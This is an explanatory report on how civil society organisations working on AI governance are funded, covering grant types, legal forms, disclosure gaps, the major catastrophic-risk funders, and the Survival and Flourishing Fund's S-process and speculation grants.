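# How civil society organisations working on AI governance are funded, and how philanthropic and public money differ across countries

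## What kinds of organisation are these, and in what forms does money reach them?

Civil society organisations, such as charities, campaign groups and non-profit think tanks, work for a public purpose and are neither governments nor profit-seeking companies. Many now work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company policies and public pressure that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some write policy papers or test new AI models for dangerous abilities. Others go to court, organise workers or march. Few could support themselves through sales, so most depend on foundations, wealthy individuals, governments or (more controversially) AI companies and their staff. The form of the funding determines much of what an organisation can do with it.

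### Five organisations and two groups

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a London think tank that studies how data and AI affect people and society. According to the institute's *Our funders*, the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set it up in early 2018 with the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and others, and still funds it. European Digital Rights, a Brussels-based network of campaigning organisations, lobbied for bans on some uses of facial recognition while the EU was writing its AI Act. METR, a US non-profit, tests the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, recruits volunteers and stages protests calling for a halt to the training of the most powerful models.

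AI Safety Asia is much smaller. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Governance of AI*, a public directory, describes it as a non-profit that wants Asian countries, starting in Southeast Asia, to take part in international AI governance. It runs a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff. *Global catastrophic risks*, a page on Manifund, where anyone can post a grant proposal, lists $100,000 raised by the group for a single meeting on AI crises at the India AI Impact Summit of 2026.

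METR, PauseAI and AI Safety Asia are catastrophic-risk organisations, which worry mainly about very large harms from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it or using it to kill on a mass scale. The Ada Lovelace Institute and European Digital Rights are rights and public-interest organisations, concerned mainly with what AI does to civil rights, work, democracy, consumers and communities. Groups of this second kind often act in large coalitions. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* cites a coalition of 150 groups among those pressing for rules in line with human rights standards, and in the United States more than 130 labour, consumer, environmental justice and technology groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" against President Trump's AI executive orders. For a union or a consumer body in such a coalition, AI work is one part of a much larger budget, so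 funding for rights and public-interest work on AI is harder to count.

The two groups overlap more than their reputations suggest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, mostly to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. But Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders, lists liability laws and labelling requirements among Tallinn's priorities, and a consumer association could support both. METR's donors include two general-purpose American foundations, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, as well as people who give specifically because they fear a catastrophe.

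Researchers differ on which organisations belong to the field. Bernholz and Blake did most of the research for *AI Civil Society Database*, a Stanford list, between July and November 2023. They looked for organisations that claim to research or develop tools for making AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical", because they wanted to check a suspicion that a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new organisations. Their criterion works well for finding specialist institutes but would miss a trade union bargaining over scheduling software, because the union does not describe itself in those words. *Profiles of Civil Society Organizations Shaping AI Governance*, a conference paper from April 2026, instead groups American organisations by role, policy area and approach to governance.

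### The forms money takes

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that gathers data on trends in AI, publishes a list of its funders, *Funders*, that includes nearly every form of payment in use. The largest entry is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, or core funding, which Epoch AI may spend on anything within its mission. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient also gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to a mathematics test for AI models. Both are project funding, which Epoch AI may spend only on the agreed work.

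Core money pays for things no project funder wants to fund, such as an accountant or three months of thinking before a project exists. Core grants need not be large. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That averages about $195,000 each.

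Donors often let someone else choose who receives their money. In a pooled fund, several donors pay in and one team makes the grants. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, runs one with "well over a dozen donors" and, it says, no dominant one. In regranting, a donor hands the choice to a person or organisation outside its own staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they approve quick grants on their own judgement. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and gave it a grant to support the programme.

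Donors can also give indirectly through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. They get tax relief as soon as they pay in, and recommend grants later. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Three gifts on Epoch AI's list came through such funds, including $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025.

Evaluators need computing time because they have to run a frontier model to test it, and running it costs money. A funder can give cash for this, as Coefficient did with a $600,000 compute budget for Epoch AI in July 2026, or a company can give the service itself. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens", tokens being the units in which companies meter the use of their models. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI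 agents. Such gifts are normally valued at the supplier's prices, which may be well above its costs, and recipients cannot use them to cover other expenses such as rent.

Contract income is payment for services. Epoch AI has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU's AI Office and a British government department, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its clients. It names these clients but does not publish what they paid. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office. Membership fees, the last form, usually come with no restrictions on their use, though members who dislike a campaign can stop paying.

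### One million dollars, from donor to salary

Suppose a donor has put $1 million into a donor-advised fund and recommends that all of it go to a regranting platform. The platform charges a fee of 5% on top of each grant, the same rate as Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026. The platform awards a one-year project grant to a think tank that wants to study how companies report AI accidents. It caps overhead at 10%, as the Foresight Institute does on some of its AI grants. The other figures in this example are invented but typical.

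| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money leaving the donor's account | $1,000,000 |
| Platform fee | −$48,000 |
| Grant that the think tank receives | $952,000 |
| Rent, accounts and management, at the 10% cap | −$95,000 |
| Computing, travel and one workshop | −$150,000 |
| Employer's taxes and benefits for four researchers | −$140,000 |
| Salaries of four researchers at $140,000 | −$560,000 |
| Left over | $7,000 |

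So a little over half of the donor's million goes to salaries. The fee causes only a small loss, but the overhead cap can cause a larger one. If running the office really costs the think tank 20% of the grant, it must cover another $95,000 from core money. An organisation funded entirely by grants like this one has no core money, so it loses money on each grant.

The restriction matters when plans change. For example, if a serious AI accident happens in month five and the director wants two of the four researchers to advise a parliamentary inquiry, the director has to ask the funder first.

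A one-year grant can also make it hard to hire and keep researchers. If hiring takes three months, $175,000 of the staff budget is still unspent at the end of the year, and the think tank must ask permission to keep it. Renewal is a bigger problem, because funders can take months to decide. Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. With a funder that slow, the think tank would have to apply again by month seven, when its new researchers had worked there for only three months and had probably published nothing. Some of them would start looking for other work. Spreading the same money over three years would still pay for about four researcher-years, but the director could offer a longer contract that a good candidate might accept. Coefficient's $25.6 million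 grant to BlueDot in 2025 provided general support over three years.

### Legal forms

Most American organisations in the field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. These charities may do research, educate the public and sue, but they may not support or oppose candidates for office, and they may lobby only up to a limit. Most can choose to have that limit set by a spending test. Under this test, a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators.

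A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, and may take some part in elections if that is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, and foundations and donor-advised funds can fund it only under cumbersome conditions. Some groups therefore run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy.

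The difference between core and project funding also matters legally. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it may give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its limit. Core funding is therefore almost the only foundation money that can pay a charity's lobbyist. The rules also make some fund managers cautious. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants in AI safety, closed in August 2026. Manifund reports that its outgoing managers partly blamed friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work.

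A British charity must have only charitable purposes and must benefit the public. In return, it pays little tax and can reclaim basic-rate income tax on gifts from individual taxpayers. It may campaign for changes in the law that would further its purposes, but it may not support a political party. A group that wants fewer restrictions can register as an ordinary non-profit company and go without the tax relief.

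Continental Europe has no single legal form for these organisations. Founders usually choose a form first, and the tax authority then decides whether the organisation qualifies for public-benefit status. It may be an association, like the German *Verein* or the international non-profit association under Belgian law that European Digital Rights uses. It may also be a foundation, such as a Dutch *stichting*, or a non-profit company, such as the Berlin *gGmbH* through which the German technology investor Jan Beckers funds AI safety. Countries differ in how much political work they allow organisations with public-benefit status to do, and some governments outside Western Europe also restrict foreign funding or require a licence for it.

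### How outsiders learn who funds whom

American tax-exempt organisations above a small size file a Form 990 every year, and anyone can read it. It lists income, spending, the pay of senior staff and the larger grants an organisation has made. The public copy that most charities release does not name their donors. Readers can find grants from private foundations in the foundations' own filings, which must list every grant paid. But if the money came through a donor-advised fund, the charity holding the account reports the grant without naming the donor who recommended it. The figures can also be old, since the usual extension lets an organisation file for 2026 as late as November 2027.

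Charities in England and Wales must file their accounts within ten months of the end of their financial year. These accounts separate restricted from unrestricted money more clearly than American filings do, but they do not have to name every donor. They can also be too broad to help. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute is one of three centres within the Nuffield Foundation, so a reader looking for its finances has to start from the foundation's accounts (Nuffield Foundation, 2024), which also cover work on family justice and bioethics.

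The EU Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby the EU's institutions, using information they supply themselves. Those without commercial interests must give their total budget and name any contributor who provides more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. A think tank with eleven equal funders therefore does not have to name any of them. Registration is also not required of groups that lobby only national governments, such as Germany's or Spain's.

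Funders' own grant databases are faster and more detailed, but they have gaps, two of which affect the Ada Lovelace Institute. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation* entry records $500,000 over two years from 2023 for the institute's work. Because the grant is filed under the parent's name, a search for the institute as recipient can easily miss it. The Ford Foundation records core support for the institute, approved in October 2024 and running to November 2026, with a total amount of $0, which is presumably a quirk of the database.

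Coefficient's public database has larger gaps. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 to the research organisation Resolution, or for more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, another safety group. Totals based on the database therefore understate grants from the field's largest funder by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Trace, a database that Manifund compiles from Form 990s, funders' lists, recipients' disclosures and estimates, is the most ambitious attempt to combine these records. Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that some totals are best guesses. For one pooled fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists $47 million in all-time giving but itemises only 9% of it, so the total gives a rough idea of the fund's size without showing who received most of the money.

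### Promised, approved, paid

Grant announcements mix up commitments, approvals and disbursements. For example, a foundation might announce in January a commitment of $3 million to a campaign group over three years. In March the two sign an agreement covering the first two years, which brings the approved amount to $2 million. By December the foundation has disbursed $1 million. A press officer could truthfully report any of these sums as the foundation's support for the group that year.

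The amount a funder announces can be much larger than the amount it has paid out, as the OpenAI Foundation shows. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, Associated Press). By 29 September, according to figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy cited by Manifund, it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, not only those on AI. It had approved agreements for more than $750 million and disbursed nearly $200 million. The foundation counts approved agreements towards its $1 billion goal, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money.

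Funders can also withdraw money between one stage of a grant and the next. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over his public statements, three days after announcing it. He had already received a smaller, faster grant, but he did not receive the rest of the money.

Recipients' announcements need the same care. FAR.AI, a research non-profit with a base in Berkeley, reported more than $30 million in "funding commitments" for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This money was promised during the year and may take several years to arrive. Adding it to the 2025 totals of Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, two of the funders behind it, would count some of the money twice. Regranting adds to the problem because the invented $1 million above could appear three times, as a gift to the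 platform, as the platform's grant, and as the think tank's income.

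## Who pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI, and how do they choose?

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, supply roughly half of the philanthropic money for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The rest comes from a few other wealthy donors and, increasingly, from newer foundations. Information about these foundations' plans is easier to find than records of what they have paid.

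### From the first grants to the collapse of FTX

Hardly any institutions funded this work in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which passed much of it on as research grants. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name until 2025) also contributed. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an Open Philanthropy essay from late 2020, lists 37 grants that the funder had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. The recipients included a security think tank at Georgetown University, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's annual spending varied widely, depending on how much time its staff had and what opportunities they found.

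Total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, by one estimate. By 2019, donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, were spending about $40 million a year on it. That year Jaan Tallinn began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Donations from cryptocurrency fortunes then brought in much larger but unpredictable amounts. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper.

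In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund. By August it had granted roughly $32 million for AI safety, nearly as much as the whole movement had spent in 2019. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund closed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others had to return grants because the creditors of a bankrupt company can reclaim some of its recent payments.

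The field then depended on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn again, and Open Philanthropy was slow to expand. Peter Favaloro, who made grants there for technical safety research, later acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

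### The position in late 2026

Manifund's digest of funders, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most complete public estimate of who gives what. It covers 13 funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that also gives to animal welfare and invests in companies. Manifund is one of the 13, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform.

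| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" this much, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Main round's recommendations |
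| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projected from grants so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Germany) | no figure | 10 | Part of a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projected from grants so far |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 1 | 4 | Mostly remaining reserves |
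| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest donor or donors. In these totals, Coefficient's share was $409 million of $566 million in 2025, or 72%. For 2026 it is $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or 54%.

Much of this apparently quick move away from dependence on one funder hasn't happened yet. Of the $852 million that Manifund expects from funders other than Coefficient in 2026, $650 million comes from four: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Each of their figures is an estimate, a ceiling or a target. If these four gave half as much as the table shows and Coefficient reached its $1 billion, Coefficient's share would be about 65%.

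The group making these decisions is also small. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have about 140 full-time posts in total, including operations and communications, with 75 of them at Coefficient. This total excludes the part-time evaluators that SFF and Lightcone Commons also rely on.

### Why the totals are soft

Some money appears in the table twice, because funders give to each other. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.77 million through Manifund's platform by 1 November, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if Coefficient had paid for every BlueDot grant, these overlaps would come to about $16 million in 2026, less than 1% of the total. Funders were already giving to each other in 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, according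 to *July 2021*, a report on the fund's payouts by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues.

Unpublished grants matter more. When Manifund checked Coefficient's public database in the autumn, it showed about $287 million for 2026, with $240.6 million from the main AI fund and $46.3 million from a second fund. That is less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The database omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, as well as $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

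The 2025 figure has a different problem, which is deciding what counts as AI work. Manifund's $409 million combines the main AI fund ($324.3 million) and the second fund ($85.0 million). Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the second fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Much of that work concerns AI, but some of it doesn't. Coefficient's own total for 2025 is $351 million, which is between the main AI fund alone and Manifund's total, though it covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and doesn't mention policy. Coefficient's share for 2025 would be 67% using the main AI fund alone and 69% using $351 million, compared with 72% using Manifund's total. "About 70%" is therefore a safe description, but 72% is too precise.

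Totals for past periods also change. In two weeks of September 2026 the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. In October the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million when seven first-quarter grants appeared in its database. A separate chart from the same organisation showed $1.52 million.

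Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Longview wrote in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, which would make it "the second largest funder in that field". It has since removed that page and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all its causes. Manifund estimates that about $60 million of that went to AI safety. Longview may still reach $200 million, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that figure. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had given the money and left the foundation out of its table.

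Manifund has published two estimates of how much money the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will provide in 2026, $40 million in its digest and $25 million in its Trace database.

The table also has omissions, which have the opposite effect. Its 13 entries don't include governments or the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund distributed that year.

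### Counting donors instead of funds

One person can give through several funds, which a table of funds doesn't show. SFF was Tallinn's fund until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him as a second funder. Of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Moskovitz is also Coefficient's main donor, so a think tank with grants from both Coefficient and SFF has less independent backing than it seems to. The think tank still benefits from having different people judge its two applications, but it is less protected if Moskovitz loses interest in AI or loses his fortune.

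The couple's own share is harder to work out because Coefficient also directs other people's money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. That was about a fifth of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed that year. If the same proportion held for AI in 2026, the couple would supply $800 million of Coefficient's $1 billion. Adding the SFF money and the roughly $5 million that Moskovitz tentatively offered for Lightcone Commons' first round would bring the couple's total to $834 million, or 45% of the table's total. Their share would be 56% if all of Coefficient's AI money came from them.

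Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who studies technology and culture, had traced more than $1 billion for work on AI "existential risk" to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

Her figure is a running total for four donors, so it can't be compared directly with Manifund's yearly figures. The closest comparison is Trace's total. On 1 November 2026, Trace listed $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, dating back to 2007. It covers many more donors and another year of fast growth, so the two totals don't conflict. Cumulative totals like these depend heavily on which grants their compilers count, for example whether they include FTX grants that recipients had to give back.

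Manifund's figures support Weiss-Blatt's point that much of the money comes from a small circle. Sacks's claim would need evidence that the grants changed what the public thinks, which these figures can't provide.

### Staff-led search at Coefficient

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. Its staff first look for intermediate goals that would make a good outcome more likely, such as better methods for checking that an AI system is safe. They then look for people who could pursue those goals, estimate what a grant might achieve, and compare the estimate with a minimum standard of benefit per dollar.

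The estimates follow a principle that Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. Staff accept that many grants will achieve nothing, provided that a few achieve a great deal. They are much less tolerant of grants that might do harm. The 2020 essay illustrates this with two invented grants of $1 million:

- One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.
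- The other has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

The chance of harm halves the value of the second grant, even though success is twice as likely as harm. Such doubts are common in AI governance. For example, tighter American regulation might reduce the danger or give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. This reasoning favours research, training and advice to governments, which seem useful under many views of the future. It counts against funding a group that campaigns for one disputed policy, since people who are equally worried about catastrophe may disagree about whether the policy would help.

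Staff can also help create the organisations they want to fund. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker writes a proposal for an organisation that doesn't exist and pitches it to possible founders. Coefficient took a similar approach in September 2026 when it launched Project Tailwind and published a list of initiatives it wanted someone to start, with funding from $200,000 for an early team to $200 million or more for a large organisation.

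This is probably the best method for moving a great deal of money quickly, because one team can see gaps across the field and pay to fill them. The average published grant from Coefficient's main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, although smaller grants may not have been published yet. The weakness is that a project can get most of this money only if someone on Coefficient's AI grant teams, which have 43 people, notices it. Someone with an unfashionable idea and no contacts on those teams has few ways to get their attention. Coefficient does hold some open calls. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited expressions of interest from anywhere in the world until 25 January 2026, and Coefficient promises decisions within three months under a standing call for training programmes, events and similar projects.

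Coefficient also invests in some for-profit AI companies, which could give it a financial interest in the policies its grantees propose. In October 2026, it said that it and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in these companies and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

### Donor advice at Longview

Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, serves donors who have no grantmaking staff. It offers its advisory service to those giving at least $1 million a year. Its advisers work out a giving strategy with the donor, research organisations that fit it and recommend grants, and the donor decides whether to fund them. Donors who give over $100,000 can instead pay into one of Longview's private funds and let its staff choose the grants. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025.

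This method can make funding less concentrated by bringing in money that Coefficient doesn't control. It suits established organisations with a clear plan and a track record that an adviser can explain to a busy client. Applicants mostly can't approach Longview, which had no open calls in November 2026. Outsiders learn little about the results because Longview doesn't publish a list of what each client gave.

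Macroscopic is similarly closed. Anyone may email it proposals, but it doesn't reply to most of them. It makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million for work on preventing the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leaves much more to outside evaluators. In what it calls the S-process (S for simulation), its funders choose four to twelve "Recommenders", who read the applications and meet several times to debate them. But the funders make the final decisions, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

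Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant already has. In the simplest version, the evaluator enters the value of the first dollar and the amount of funding at which another dollar would do no good, and the software joins the two points with a straight line. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators to show how much they want to defer to each. A program then gives the evaluators turns, and at each turn it allocates a small sum to whichever applicant that evaluator thinks would do the most good with the next dollar.

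Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to divide among a research lab, a protest campaign and a policy institute. They take turns allocating $50,000 at a time (the real program uses much smaller steps).

- Ana values the lab's first dollar at 1.0 and thinks the lab could use $400,000. She sees no value in the campaign.
- Ben values the campaign's first dollar at 1.0 and thinks the campaign could use $200,000. He sees no value in the lab.
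- Both value the institute's first dollar at 0.6 and think the institute could use $300,000.

| Turn | Evaluator | Value of the next dollar | Recipient of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lab 1.00, institute 0.60 | Lab |
| 2 | Ben | Campaign 1.00, institute 0.60 | Campaign |
| 3 | Ana | Lab 0.875, institute 0.60 | Lab |
| 4 | Ben | Campaign 0.75, institute 0.60 | Campaign |
| 5 | Ana | Lab 0.75, institute 0.60 | Lab |
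| 6 | Ben | Campaign 0.50, institute 0.60 | Institute |

The lab gets $150,000, the campaign $100,000 and the institute $50,000. If the program had averaged the two evaluators' curves and worked down from the highest value, the institute would have received $150,000, the lab $100,000 and the campaign $50,000. The institute gets the least under the S-process even though it is the only applicant that both evaluators like. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says this is deliberate, to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

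The example also shows why applicants benefit from asking for a lot. If the campaign persuaded Ben that it could use $400,000, its value after the first $100,000 would be 0.75 instead of 0.50. The campaign would then also win Ben's last turn, and the institute would get nothing. The funders' trust matters just as much. If they gave Ana four of the six turns, the lab would get $200,000 and the institute would again get nothing.

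Real rounds show the same pattern. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by the group of evaluators behind it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, received a recommendation of $1.607 million. All but $46,000 came from three evaluators in what SFF calls its Freedom Track. (Two evaluators in the larger Main Track help to run the institute, and in earlier rounds SFF barred evaluators from funding groups with which they had a conflict of interest.)

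The turn-taking rule can leave broadly acceptable applicants underfunded. SFF has partly corrected for this by adding a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025 this evaluator accounted for much of the money recommended for two such applicants: $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, and $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that began at Oxford.

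Even the people who run the process find it hard to predict. Before the 2026 round, Survival and Flourishing Fund staff expected the six Main Track evaluators to allocate $10–20 million and each of the two specialised tracks to allocate $2–4 million. The Freedom Track ended up with $31.22 million, about half of the round, presumably because the funders deferred heavily to its evaluators. The track's name is a poor guide to where its money goes. In 2025, Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all tracks combined.

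SFF also announces its recommendations before all the money has been paid. When it announced $34.33 million in 2025, it had paid out only $6.15 million. Another $9.71 million was matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money from other donors. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on him. About $29 million of the 2025 total was for AI, so the $35 million in Manifund's table overstates SFF's AI giving that year.

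In 2026, during a dispute that also involved grantees' public statements, the company that administers the process did not forward some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFF afterwards described a new panel of nine outside organisations that gives non-binding opinions on contested proposals. SFF has named four of them, and three (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on its list of recommended grantees in 2025.

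### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes months to award grants through its S-process, but its quick grants can take as little as a week. SFF's 40 or so regrantors, called Speculators, approve the quick grants from Tallinn's money. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, and *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains how each Speculator's share grows or shrinks.

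If a Speculator with a $200,000 budget approves $50,000 for a new institute, she has $150,000 left. SFF deducts the $50,000 from the institute's recommended grant in the next full round. If that recommendation is $120,000, the institute gets another $70,000. If it is $30,000, the institute gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The round's evaluators also judge the early grant later. In SFF's example, they decide that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use of money. Tallinn has chosen to reward early grants at three times their judged value, so the Speculator's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. The Speculator never owns this money and gains only the right to recommend more grants.

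The scheme gives quick money to people whom a Speculator already trusts. In 2025 the Secure AI Project, an American policy group, had received $520,000 in speculation grants before the full round valued its work at $383,000. Speculators also have a reason to guess what the next round's evaluators will like, because their budgets shrink if they often back projects that those evaluators would reject. Because only a speculation grant guarantees that the full round will consider an application, an applicant whom no Speculator likes may never reach the evaluators.

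### Regranting, open platforms and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

On Manifund, individual regrantors have their own budgets and decide alone which posted proposals to fund. The platform distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and 1 November 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. A regrantor can approve a project in days, even if a committee would have rejected it, but can also make a bad grant that a colleague would have stopped. Money for such projects is scarce. grantmaking.ai, an initiative under Manifund, had $1 million to give in 2026 and funded 33 of 581 applications, about one in 18.

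Lightcone Commons tries to combine the S-process with faster decisions. It also gives some invited people budgets for immediate grants. Oliver Habryka, who helped to design the S-process, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 and hopes eventually to run a round every month. The first round was meant to distribute $15–25 million and grew to about $45 million. Tallinn offered $10 million of this on condition that other funders matched it. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of recipients.

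Lightcone Commons is a new funding channel, but it relies on many of the same evaluators as SFF. At least five of its 15 confirmed evaluators, including Habryka, are on SFF's public list of Speculators. The overlap may be larger, because most Speculators haven't made their names public. An applicant that SFF has already turned down may therefore not get an independent assessment from Lightcone Commons.

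For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for a person without an employer to apply. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5–6 million in total. Grants were typically between $10,000 and $150,000. The fund also depended on large donors, and about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

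The fund's managers said it closed in August 2026 partly because grants to individuals and companies were difficult to administer. A charity has to show that money paid to a private person or a company serves a charitable purpose, and checking this can take as long for $20,000 as for $2 million. That is a serious problem for a fund set up to make small grants to such recipients. But it may not fully explain the closure, because the fund had almost stopped making grants before then. It recorded only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total.

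Several of the managers plan to continue part-time through Lightcone Commons and another small fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million is for existing applicants, and the other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head and similar grant sizes, but had published no grants by 1 November.

BlueDot has taken over much of the grantmaking to individuals. By the same date it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. Applicants for the larger grants wait 12 days on average, compared with the six to eight weeks the Transformative AI Fund quotes. Coefficient provided at least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

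## Who pays for work on AI and civil rights, labour and democracy?

Rights and public-interest organisations get most of their philanthropic money for AI from foundations that already funded work on human rights, journalism or democracy. Few of these foundations have a separate AI budget, so their AI spending is harder to add up than the spending of Manifund's 13 catastrophic-risk funders. Some also give through two pooled funds, Humanity AI in the United States and the European AI & Society Fund, whose grants are easier to trace.

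### How older foundations came to AI

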